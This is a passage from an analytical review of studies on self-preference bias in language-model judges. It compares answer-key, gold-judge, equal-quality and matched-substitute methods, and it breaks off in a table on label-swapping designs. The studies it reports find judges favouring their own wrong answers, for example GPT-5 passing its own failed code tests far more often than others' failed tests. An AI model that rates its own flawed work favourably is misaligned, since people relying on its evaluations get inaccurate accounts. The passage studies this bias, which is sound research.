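The harmful rate also has a weakness, because it too depends on the choice of opponent. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's rate was 100% against each of the five weaker opponents, but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A weak model seldom solves a problem that Qwen misses, so each 100% figure probably rests on only a few problems, yet it counts as much in the average as either of the other two. On the factual questions, the rate ranged from 20.7% against GPT-4o to 100% against Llama-3.2-1B. A small model may also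 explain its correct choice poorly, and a judge that reads the explanation could reject the answer for that reason.

Some of the published figures also cannot come from the same set of verdicts. For Qwen2.5-3B against Mistral-7B in mathematics, the deserved share is 100%, which rules out undeserved wins, but the harmful rate is 71.4%. The harmful rates may come from a forced choice and the deserved shares from verdicts that allowed ties. If so, the table's columns describe the judges under different rules, and combining them would not give a valid estimate of bias.

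Letting the judge reason before its verdict reduced the harmful rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 56.9% to 19.3% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 34.3% to 21.2%. Models trained for long reasoning had lower rates still, at 17.0% and 17.6%, but these were different models judging their own, different answers. A judge that works through the problem again may simply find its mistake. This suggests that much of the harmful rate comes from repeating an error, which a judge could do whoever wrote the answer. (Testing that requires another model's equally wrong answer, the subject of the next section.)

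### Outside judges as the standard

Most of the questions that people put to language models have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the key with three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and called them gold judges. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

DBG = own answers' win rate according to the judge − own answers' win rate according to the gold judges

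Chen, Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models on 500 items each from AlpacaEval (open-ended requests), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a German-to-English translation set. To limit the effect of length, they told the models to keep their AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA answers within 200 words.

The tested judges had to choose one answer from each pair in both orders. The researchers averaged each answer's probability over the two orders and declared the answer with the higher average the winner. This works better than either rule in the news-summary experiments. In the model with an own-answer advantage *s* and a slot advantage *b*, the average probability of the judge's own answer is above one half exactly when *s* is above zero, however large *b* is. The method keeps every pair but discards the strength of the preference.

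Subtracting the gold judges' win rate can change the conclusion about self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. That difference suggests mild self-preference by one or both models. But the gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points, meaning it rated its own answers slightly lower than the gold judges did.

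Smaller models had much higher scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 for the 14B version. When the untuned Llama-3.1-8B was paired with the 70B version, the score was 21.6 for the 8B model and 0.4 for the 70B. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference.

Poor judging could produce the same pattern, much as position bias raised Llama 2's score on the news summaries. A judge that chooses at random gives its own answers about 50%, so its DBG score is about 40 points if the gold judges give those answers 10%. This probably explains much of the 25.6 points that Llama-3.1-8B scored against its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other published figures imply that the gold judges gave the untuned model's answers about 18%, so it must have given them about 44% itself, which is closer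 to random choice than to a preference for its own work. Random judging also lowers the score of a model whose answers are better than its opponent's, so it can hide real self-preference.

The DBG score also shrinks when one answer is clearly better, just as a strong slot effect shrinks the visible effect of self-preference. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, rated itself at 93.0% against the gold judges' 92.4%, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rated itself at 62.8% against 60.2%. Their DBG scores are 0.6 and 2.6, but the gaps in log-odds are nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.11. On 500 questions, the DBG scores amount to 3 and 13 verdicts.

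Rewriting both answers in one style lowered the self-preference scores. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. DeepSeek-V3 was not used as a gold judge in this test. The drop could mean that Llama-3.1-8B had favoured its own style. But using a single strong rewriter may also have narrowed the gap in quality between the answers, in which case a random judge's score would fall too.

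### Reversals can change the sign

Whether Claude-3.5-Haiku appears to favor its own answers depends on how reversed verdicts, those that change when the answers swap places, are handled. Chen, Wang and colleagues could not obtain this commercial model's probabilities, so they counted reversed verdicts as ties and then excluded them. Haiku picked its own answer in both orders on 51.8% of pairs, picked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's in both orders on 1.8%, and reversed its verdict on the other 46.4%. Excluding the reversals raises Haiku's preference for its own answers from 51.8% of all pairs to 96.6% of the remaining pairs. The gold judges preferred Haiku's answers 88.0% of the time.

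| Treatment of reversals | Haiku's own win rate | Difference from the gold judges |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 96.6% | +8.6 points |
| Half a win each | 75.0% | −13.0 points |

Chen, Wang and colleagues read the first row as a possible sign of self-preference and call for further work using the model's probabilities. The second row, calculated from their counts, would suggest the opposite. Neither comparison is fair, because half credit pulls Haiku's rate towards 50% and the exclusion means Haiku and the gold judges are scored on different pairs. At a minimum, the gold win rate should be calculated on the same order-consistent pairs as the judge's.

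### Are the gold judges fair?

If the gold judges have the same preference as the judge under test, they can hide that preference, as the comparison judges can in the GPT-OSS test. Combining three judges helps if their errors are unrelated, but there is good evidence that their errors are related.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had 100 human labels. The judges made so many of the same mistakes that they carried about as much information as two independent voters. The calculation uses the average correlation *r* between the errors of two judges:

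effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes. The correlation was 0.44 on a separate test of paired answers, which is closer to the task here. Three gold judges with similar correlations would be worth about 1.6 or 1.7 votes. Using models from different companies did not help much, since each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different families.

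Shared mistakes may favor one answer over the other, which would distort the DBG score. In tests with answer keys, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept a wrong answer when they would have made the same mistake. Some also overrated models from their own provider. Gold judges like these would rate a weak model's answers too highly, so the DBG score would understate that model's self-preference.

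Gold judges may also favour models related to them. Google made both Gemini-1.5-Flash, a gold judge, and the Gemma models under test. DeepSeek-V3 helped to judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which another DeepSeek model had helped to train and which had a DBG score of 4.8. If one gold judge in three favoured related models by the 3.4 to 8.4 points that Awuni and colleagues found, the gold win rate might rise by one to three points, which is as large as many of the bigger models' scores.

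Chen, Wang and colleagues checked the gold judges against human annotators on 100 requests. The gold judges gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a 66% win rate over the 8B version, the annotators gave it 63%, and the two agreed on 74% of requests. At those win rates, chance would produce 54% agreement. The check supports using the gold judges as a rough guide, but the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about five points, so the check could not have revealed a bias of two or three points. A DBG score of 2 could therefore come entirely from bias in the gold judges, while a score of 20 needs another explanation, which may be poor judging rather than self-preference.

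### Pairs of equal quality

An experimenter can choose pairs of answers that hardly differ in quality, instead of subtracting the effect of quality afterwards. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders, and had to pick one each time.

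The main measure is the Probabilistic Inclination Ratio, or PIR:

PIR = pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders ÷ all equal-quality pairs that include its own answer

For the baseline, Null-PIR, the same judge compares two other models' answers that are equal to each other and to its own. The experimenter names one of them the target:

Null-PIR = pairs in which the judge picks the target in both orders ÷ all such pairs

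The measured bias is PIR minus Null-PIR. Yang and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes position effects as well as general preferences, such as a liking for long answers. It does the first but not the second. By definition, the baseline includes each pair twice, once with each answer as the target. An order-consistent verdict therefore counts as one hit and one miss, and a reversal as two misses, whatever the answers look like. So

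Null-PIR = ½ × share of order-consistent verdicts on other models' answers

Null-PIR is a useful baseline for the effect of answer order. A neutral judge that reverses 40% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped should pick its own answer in both orders in 30% of pairs, which matches its Null-PIR. Suppose instead that a judge always picks the longer answer and writes the longer answer in 80% of its pairs. Its PIR is 80%, its Null-PIR is 50%, and its measured bias is 30 points. One may call that self-preference, since the quality scores do not justify the wins, but the baseline has not removed the effect of the judge's preference for length.

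The last column of the table shows how often each judge found the better answer in 100 pairs with scores at least 2.5 points apart. (Some differences are a tenth of a point off because of rounding.)

| Judge | PIR | Null-PIR | Difference in points | Clear pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
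| Gemma-3-12B | 59.8% | 41.8% | +18.1 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 | 85% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.0% | 41.5% | +9.5 | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
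| Kimi-Linear-48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −4.3 | 85% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 3.0% | 8.2% | −5.2 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 | 55% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −10.2 | 51% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 | 83% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

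Eight judges appear to favour themselves and nine appear to disfavour themselves. The differences for Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Llama-3.2-3B are too small to distinguish from chance under the paper's rule.

A difference near zero can mean that the judge is impartial or that the test provides no evidence either way. DeepSeek-V3-0324 gave consistent verdicts on about 74% of other models' pairs (twice its Null-PIR), so its small difference is informative. Llama-3.2-3B was consistent on only about 1%, so almost all its verdicts depended on the slot each answer appeared in, and the test could not have detected self-preference.

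The negative results are harder to interpret, because PIR does not distinguish losses from reversals. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 picked its own answer in both orders on only 19.3% of pairs. In the other 80.7%, it may have mostly picked the opponent's answer both times, or it may have reversed its verdict more often when its own answer was present. Reporting how often the opponent won in both orders would show which happened. This ambiguity matters much less for the strongest positive result. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders on 74.1% of pairs, so the opponent cannot have won more than 25.9%.

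GLM-4.5-Air judged only 52% of the clear pairs correctly, which looks like guessing, yet its Null-PIR implies consistent verdicts on 83% of pairs. A judge that guessed or chose by position would not be that consistent, so one of the two results is suspect. The breakdown by task type also has problems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's overall difference is 12.4 points, but its reported differences are at least 33.6 points in each of the three categories that make up 86 of the 100 requests.

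### How equal is equal?

The scores are not precise enough to support a threshold as strict as 0.25. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, and their scores had a correlation of 0.66. Two answers with the same average score may therefore differ in quality.

The scoring error may not cancel out. When a strong model's answer has the same score as a weak model's, the strong model's answer was probably scored slightly too low and the weak model's slightly too high. If the two scorers' errors are independent, their average score has a reliability of about 0.79, and roughly a fifth of the usual quality gap between the models would remain after matching. Some of the strong model's extra wins could then be due to better answers.

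Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic "equal" or "unequal" labels on 79.8% of difficult pairs. This supports the method, but the figure combines both labels, and the relevant rate here is how often the experts also considered the "equal" pairs equal.

The extreme results do not depend on the exact threshold. When Yang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 0.75, LongCat's difference stayed between 26.6 and 33.6 points, and Claude's between −19.6 and −22.8. But every threshold relies on the same two scorers. If both undervalued something in LongCat's answers that LongCat itself recognized, changing the threshold would not reveal it.

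### Three measures, three kinds of bias

Each method relies on a different assumption and leaves out different pairs.

| Method | Main assumption | Pairs it leaves out | Reversed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The correct answer is the better one | Both right, both wrong, or no key | Tie |
| Gold judges | The outside judges do not favour either model | None, but lopsided pairs add little | Winner by averaged probability, where available |
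| Equal quality | Equal scores mean equal quality | Any pair with a clear difference | Count as a failure to pick the own answer |

An answer key gives the firmest standard, but it excludes choices between two good answers, where taste matters most. Matching for quality focuses on those choices, but it uses the pairs on which judges most often reverse their verdicts when the answer order is swapped. It also cannot show whether a judge would prefer its own answer when that answer is clearly wrong. The gold-judge method covers both situations and comes closest to measuring how much a model would gain on a benchmark by judging itself.

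A capable model makes few mistakes, so defending most of them barely changes its overall win rate. This helps to explain why the three papers report different but compatible results for strong models. Harmful self-preference rose with ability in the tests with answer keys, the DBG score fell with model size, and Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between answer quality and bias. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had a harmful self-preference rate of 86% in mathematics but a slightly negative DBG score against Llama-3.1-70B on open-ended requests.

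Researchers can also combine the methods. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has judges check answers against lists of separate criteria. When the judge's own model was compared only with models of similar quality, self-preference shrank in some cases but did not disappear. A stricter version compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time and kept only the criteria that both models' answers had failed. This gave GPT-5 equal opportunity to overlook failures in its own answers and in the other model's, which an answer key alone does not do.

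## Replacing the judge's answer with another model's equally wrong one

A model that fails a mathematics problem may also be a poor judge of other answers to it. If it votes for its own wrong answer over a correct one, it may be favouring its own work or may be unable to identify the correct answer. In the second case, it would be just as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer. The harmful rate from the answer-key tests counts both kinds of vote.

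Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student in an exam. A student who cannot solve a problem unaided may also choose badly between two printed solutions, by guessing or going by how they look. Roytburg and colleagues argue that if a judge does prefer its own work, it should decide worse when its own answer is in the pair than when both answers come from other models, and their control compares these two cases.

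### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

The control concentrates on one part of the bias score. Let *w* be the share of pairs in which the own answer is better according to the gold label. Let *h* be the average probability the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and *m* the average probability when it is better. (So *h* is the harmful rate with probabilities in place of wins.) The bias defined earlier then splits in two:

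bias = (1 − *w*) × *h* − *w* × (1 − *m*)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term unearned credit and the second unrecognized merit. In the 100-pair example from the first section, they are 15 and 5 points, and the bias is the difference, 10 points.

Because the terms have opposite signs, a judge can have a bias of zero even if it often votes for its own bad answers and equally often rejects its own good ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore test *h* directly.

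But *h* can be high without any self-preference, since a judge that tossed a coin would have a harmful rate of about 50%.

### Building the matched control

The matched control keeps the question and the opponent's answer, and changes only the answer that competes with it.

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than the opponent's, according to the gold label.
2. Find another model whose answer to that question is also worse than the same opponent's answer. This is the substitute.
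3. Ask the judge to compare its own answer with the opponent's, and record the probability it gives its own.
4. Ask the judge to compare the substitute with the opponent's answer, and record the probability it gives the substitute.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

In symbols, if *s*(*A*, *R*) is the probability that the judge votes for answer *A* over the opponent's answer *R*, the difference on one question is

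*d* = *s*(own, *R*) − *s*(substitute, *R*)

If several models qualify as substitutes, the procedure averages their probabilities before calculating *d*. For example, if a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.55 and gives three substitutes 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, the substitutes average 0.45 and *d* is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

A paired t-test then asks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce:

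*t* = mean of *d* ÷ √(variance of *d* / *N*)

where *N* is the number of examples. The pairing matters because questions vary in difficulty. A problem that confuses the judge will tend to raise both probabilities, and subtracting within the question removes that shared part. The test is one-sided: it asks only whether the judge favours its own answers, so a judge that strongly disfavours them gets a *p*-value near 1.

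### Re-testing four earlier experiments

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, using 16 models and nine datasets. They re-ran the answer-key tests on mathematics, facts and code; the gold-judge tests on open-ended requests, truthfulness and translation; the QuALITY reading test used to study disguised answers; and the news-summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. They report a total of 37,448 pairs, but the counts in their main results table add up to about 23,400.

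The table below shows eight of the 54 results. The substitute column is calculated as the judge's rate for its own answers minus the difference.

| Judge and task | Examples | Own worse answer | Substitute | Difference in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, facts (MMLU) | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | < 0.0001 |
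| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 0.0004 |
| Llama-4-Scout, reading | 2,146 | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts (MMLU) | 145 | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 71 | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts (MMLU) | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 1.000 |

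Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B have similar harmful rates in mathematics, but they differ under the control. The 3B model voted for other models' wrong answers as often as for its own, almost exactly half the time. The 72B model voted for its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than for the substitutes. That estimate comes from only 20 examples, and its *p*-value implies a standard error of about five points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 points.

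Of the 54 results, 28 show a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers, and 21 show a difference of zero or below. The significant results include all six on truthfulness and translation, seven of 11 on facts and seven of 11 on code, but only two of 11 on mathematics and none of the four on news summaries. Some of the mathematics results may have missed significance for lack of data. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had a difference of 9.4 points in mathematics, but from only 29 examples (*p* = 0.051).

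The *p*-values for the open-ended requests are probably too small. The original data has 500 requests and Qwen2.5-0.5B faced a single opponent on that task, yet its result lists 1,476 examples. Some requests must therefore appear more than once, perhaps with different substitutes. A t-test that treats repeated uses of one answer as independent will overstate the evidence. This matters little for a difference of 22.9 points, but a small effect could lose its significance if the test accounted for the repeats.

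### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the control explains 89.6% of measured self-preference on average and that 10.4% exceeds it. (Their conference abstract words the figure differently, but this reading fits the results table.) The number agrees closely with a plain average over the 50 results outside news summaries, where each result contributes

share explained = substitute's rate ÷ own answer's rate

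For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, this is 34.1 / 54.1, or 63%. For Llama-3.1-8B on facts, it is 99%.

The average depends partly on judges that favoured the substitutes. Llama-3.2-3B's result on facts is 167%, which offsets results where the control explained far less than 100%. Capping each result at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The average also weights every result equally, whether it rests on 20 examples or 2,341.

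The share explained is a poor guide to how strongly a judge favours itself, because the same difference is a larger share of a low harmful rate than of a high one. If a judge prefers its own wrong answers 10 percentage points more often than the substitutes, the control explains 80% of the harmful rate when that rate is 50%, but only 33% when it is 15%. The difference in percentage points is more useful for comparing judges.

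Still, the main finding is that most votes for a judge's own bad answer in these experiments would also have gone to another model's bad answer in its place. Hiding who wrote the answers can't correct those votes, but using a judge that is better at the task could.

The control also changes which judges look worst, so an experimenter who relied on the uncontrolled rates would have tried to remove self-preference from the wrong model first. In the code tests, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest harmful rate of the 11 judges (50.1%) and Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest (25.8%). After the control, the 3B model's difference was −0.4 points and the 72B model's was +10.3, the highest of all.

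Roytburg and colleagues also argue from entropy, which measures how undecided a vote is. Entropy is 1 bit when the judge gives each answer a 50% probability and 0 when it is certain. Judges that were undecided about their own wrong answers were about equally undecided about the substitutes, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. The researchers take this as a sign that uncertainty, not authorship, drives the votes. However, entropy does not show which answer the judge favours. A judge that gave its own wrong answers a 70% probability and the substitutes 30% would have an entropy of 0.88 bits in both cases, despite the 40-point gap.

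### When the subtraction removes a slot effect

Roytburg and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. The matched control also protects against position bias, because the substitute can take the same slot as the judge's own answer. If the first slot adds 15 points to any answer, a judge that would otherwise give its own answer 40% and the substitute 30% will give them 55% and 45% when each is placed first. The difference is 10 points either way, so even a test in a single order would measure it correctly.

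This control fails if the judge's own answer and the substitute don't appear first equally often. In the earlier log-odds model, with no preference between the answers and a slot advantage of *b* = 1, an answer that always comes first is chosen 73% of the time, and one that appears equally often in both slots is chosen 50% of the time. If the experimenter always put the judge's own answer first but showed the substitutes in both orders, they would measure 23 points of self-preference where there is none.

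When the slot effect adds to log-odds instead of probabilities, putting both answers in the same slots equally often is not enough to recover the size of the preference. As in the earlier example, a strong slot effect can shrink a 12-point preference to about two points, even when both orders are averaged. The subtraction still cannot produce a false preference here, because two answers with the same advantage always get the same average.

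A more serious problem arises if the slot matters more in one comparison than in the other. Imagine that the own answer and the substitute are equally bad, each with a disadvantage of 1 against the opponent's answer:

| Comparison | Slot advantage *b* | Shown first | Shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 3 | 88.1% | 1.8% | 44.9% |
| Substitute | 1 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 31.0% |

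The control would show 14 points of self-preference even though the judge has no preference for its own answer. A strong slot effect pulls averages towards 50%, which raises the win rate of an answer that should lose, and in this test both the judge's answer and the substitute should lose. The false result could occur if the judge found it harder to tell its own answer from the opponent's than to tell the substitute from the opponent's. Publishing the forward and backward probabilities for both comparisons would reveal this.

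A lopsided contest can also shrink the difference, as it did with the DBG scores. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 99.6% against Mistral-7B and gave the substitutes 94.7%, so it favored a wrong answer over Mistral's right one even when another model had written it. Against GPT-4o, the figures were 40.6% and 17.6%. The difference is 4.9 points against Mistral and 23.0 against GPT-4o, but in log-odds the Mistral difference is larger, at 2.6 compared with 1.2. Both differences rest on a handful of problems, so their ranking means little.

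The prompts for mathematics, facts and code also let the judge declare a tie. If ties kept their own share of the probability, the judge might give a substitute less probability than its own answer because it declared more ties, even if it was no more likely to vote for the correct answer.

### Is the substitute really equally bad?

Two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. One wrong solution to a math problem may contain a single slip in the last line, while another makes no sense from the start. Even a judge with no self-preference would vote for the first more often than for the second.

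This error would probably make strong models appear to favour themselves and weak models appear to disfavour themselves. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so substitutes from weaker models would look worse, while a weak model's substitutes would often be better than its own answer. The results roughly fit this pattern. On factual questions, the differences are +19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and +2.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, and +23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B and −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that larger models still show more self-preference after the control, but a mismatch in answer quality could produce some of the same trend.

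The most likely explanation for the news-summary results is that the substitutes were better than GPT-4's own summaries. They came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all much newer than GPT-4. GPT-5.2 supplied the gold labels. A substitute may have lost narrowly to the opponent's summary where GPT-4's lost badly, and the two would still count as matched. GPT-4's 17.8-point preference for the substitutes could therefore reflect their higher quality. The re-test removes the evidence that GPT-4 favoured its losing summaries, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was impartial.

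In the first of several checks, Roytburg and colleagues compared each judge's win rate, according to the gold labels, with the average win rate of its substitutes. The two rates were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.85. Stronger models supply fewer substitutes because they seldom fail the same questions as the judge, which keeps the average near the judge's own level. But the judge and its substitutes faced the same opponents, so an easy opponent raises both win rates, which alone would produce some correlation. The check also gives little information about how bad the losing answers were.

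They also excluded substitutes from the judge's own model family. A judge that favors answers from its own family would favor those substitutes too, so the subtraction would hide part of its self-preference. The exclusion changed the results only marginally.

Two checks restricted the substitutes further. One kept only substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so only the reasoning differed. The other used only substitutes from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table shows the average differences, in points, over mathematics, facts and code for five of the 11 judges, with standard errors in brackets.

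| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 (1.9) | −5.4 (2.8) | −3.7 (4.2) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 (1.4) | −4.8 (2.1) | −6.1 (1.0) |

The estimates for four of the 11 judges change sign from one column to another, so Roytburg and colleagues seem too generous in describing the results as consistent in direction. With the two closest models as substitutes, only Qwen2.5-72B prefers its own answers by more than twice the standard error. Larger standard errors partly explain this, but Qwen2.5-32B's estimate also fell by two thirds, as one would expect if weaker substitutes had inflated it.

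For some judges, the same-answer check does suggest self-preference. A judge that still rates its own wrong answer as correct will reject a substitute that reached a different one, which would look like self-preference even if authorship played no part. Requiring the substitute to have the same wrong answer removes that cause. Three large judges still clearly favoured their own version, and Llama-3.3-70B's difference tripled. Something in the reasoning or style of their own answers seems to have influenced their choice, unless their reasoning was better.

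A judge may favour its own answers in general and also be especially likely to miss its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this with models that accept or reject answers to questions about medical images. The models could favour their own answers over other models' whether the answers were right or wrong, but on average the preference was stronger for wrong ones. A general preference should be about equally strong in both cases, so the difference suggests that models also repeat their errors when they check their answers. The main test by Roytburg and colleagues can't separate the two effects because it uses only pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse.

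An outside judge could help to settle the question of quality. It would compare the same own answer and the same substitute with the same opponent's answer:

adjusted difference = judge's difference − outside judge's difference

If the judge scores its own wrong answers 20 points higher than the substitutes, and an outside judge scores them 12 points higher, quality accounts for up to 12 of the 20 points. The method assumes the outside judge doesn't share the first judge's preferences or mistakes.

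### A newer judge and failed code tests

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* applies a similar control without pairs, so no slot effect can arise. In its coding experiment, the judge reads one program at a time and predicts whether it passes a given test. Running the program supplies the gold label. The measure is a ratio instead of a difference:

ratio = rate at which the judge passes its own failed tests ÷ average rate for unrelated models' failed tests

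GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38.0%) of the 337 tests that its own code had failed. The average for unrelated models' code was 1.9%, so the rate for its own code was 20 times as high.

Much of this could be because GPT-5's errors are hard to spot. The researchers measured difficulty by how often all 12 judges in the experiment were right about a program. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs that the judges assessed correctly less than 70% of the time, compared with 19% for the small Gemma-3-4B. Better models' mistakes were harder to judge, which supports the objection to using weaker models' answers as substitutes.

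Difficulty did not fully explain GPT-5's ratio. Among programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups for which the paper's main text gives figures, and 7.4 in the next hardest. In the stricter comparison, limited to tests that both models' code had failed, GPT-5 marked its own failures as passes 7.1 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B's, 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3-235B's. Each of these comparisons used fewer than 250 tests, but all the lower confidence limits were above 3.

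One error can be harder to spot than another even when both fail the same test, so other judges' verdicts are useful here too. A majority vote of five judges, one of them GPT-5, wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as unrelated models' failures. Very roughly, a factor of four reflects errors that deceive judges in general, which leaves a factor of about five specific to GPT-5 as the judge. That remaining preference is large, but it could still come from GPT-5 repeating the misunderstanding that caused the bug.

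### Reasoning before the verdict

In the original answer-key tests, reasoning before the verdict cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate in mathematics by about two thirds. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with five judges told to think step by step. This time Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell only slightly, from 49.7% to 46.6%.

The averages below, calculated from their results for the five judges, separate votes for the judges' own wrong answers from votes for the substitutes.

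| Task and method | Own wrong answer | Substitute | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, direct verdict | 37.8% | 35.7% | +2.1 |
| Mathematics, reasoning first | 36.9% | 28.4% | +8.5 |
| Facts, direct verdict | 56.3% | 43.5% | +12.8 |
| Facts, reasoning first | 60.2% | 57.6% | +2.7 |
| Code, direct verdict | 30.9% | 26.1% | +4.8 |
| Code, reasoning first | 28.7% | 26.6% | +2.1 |

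Roytburg and colleagues call the effect of reasoning inconsistent and describe a rise in self-preference on facts, which is a rise in the harmful rate. Self-preference on facts, as measured by the controlled difference, fell for all five judges. It fell because they became much more willing to vote for other models' wrong answers as well, which made their judging worse.

In mathematics, reasoning seems to have helped the judges reject other models' wrong answers but not their own. They may have repeated their original mistakes while reasoning. The increase came mainly from Qwen2.5-14B, whose difference went from −2.8 to +18.4 points, and Qwen2.5-7B, whose difference doubled to 18.9. The number of examples also changed, from 28 to 122 for Qwen2.5-14B, so the figures with and without reasoning are not directly comparable.

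More reasoning did not appear to remove the preference in newer judges. The rubric experiments varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of following simple, checkable instructions. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7, with wide margins of error because its own answers failed only 32 instructions. Claude's accuracy as a judge rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at low effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56.

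## Telling the judge which answer is its own

Nearly every test described so far hid the authors' names. If a judge still favours its own answer in such a test, the cause must be something in the text, such as a familiar style or a mistake that the judge repeats. A judge that knows which answer is its own may also react to that knowledge. A test can therefore measure a preference for text the judge wrote, a preference for text labelled as its own, or both.

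A judge may prefer answers labeled as its own, or it may prefer the text it wrote whatever the label. Hiding the labels removes only the first preference. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to label some answers falsely, because if every label were true, the "own" label would always appear with the judge's own text.

### Eight cells for one pair

For each pair, the experimenter labels the judge's own answer "yours" in one version and the opponent's answer "yours" in another, and runs both versions in both orders. Each of the resulting four prompts shows two answers, so together they cover all eight combinations of true author, label and slot.

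| True author | Label | Slot | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | "yours" | first | 1 |
| Judge | "yours" | second | 2 |
| Judge | "another model's" | first | 3 |
| Judge | "another model's" | second | 4 |
| Opponent | "yours" | first | 4 |
| Opponent | "yours" | second | 3 |
| Opponent | "another model's" | first | 2 |
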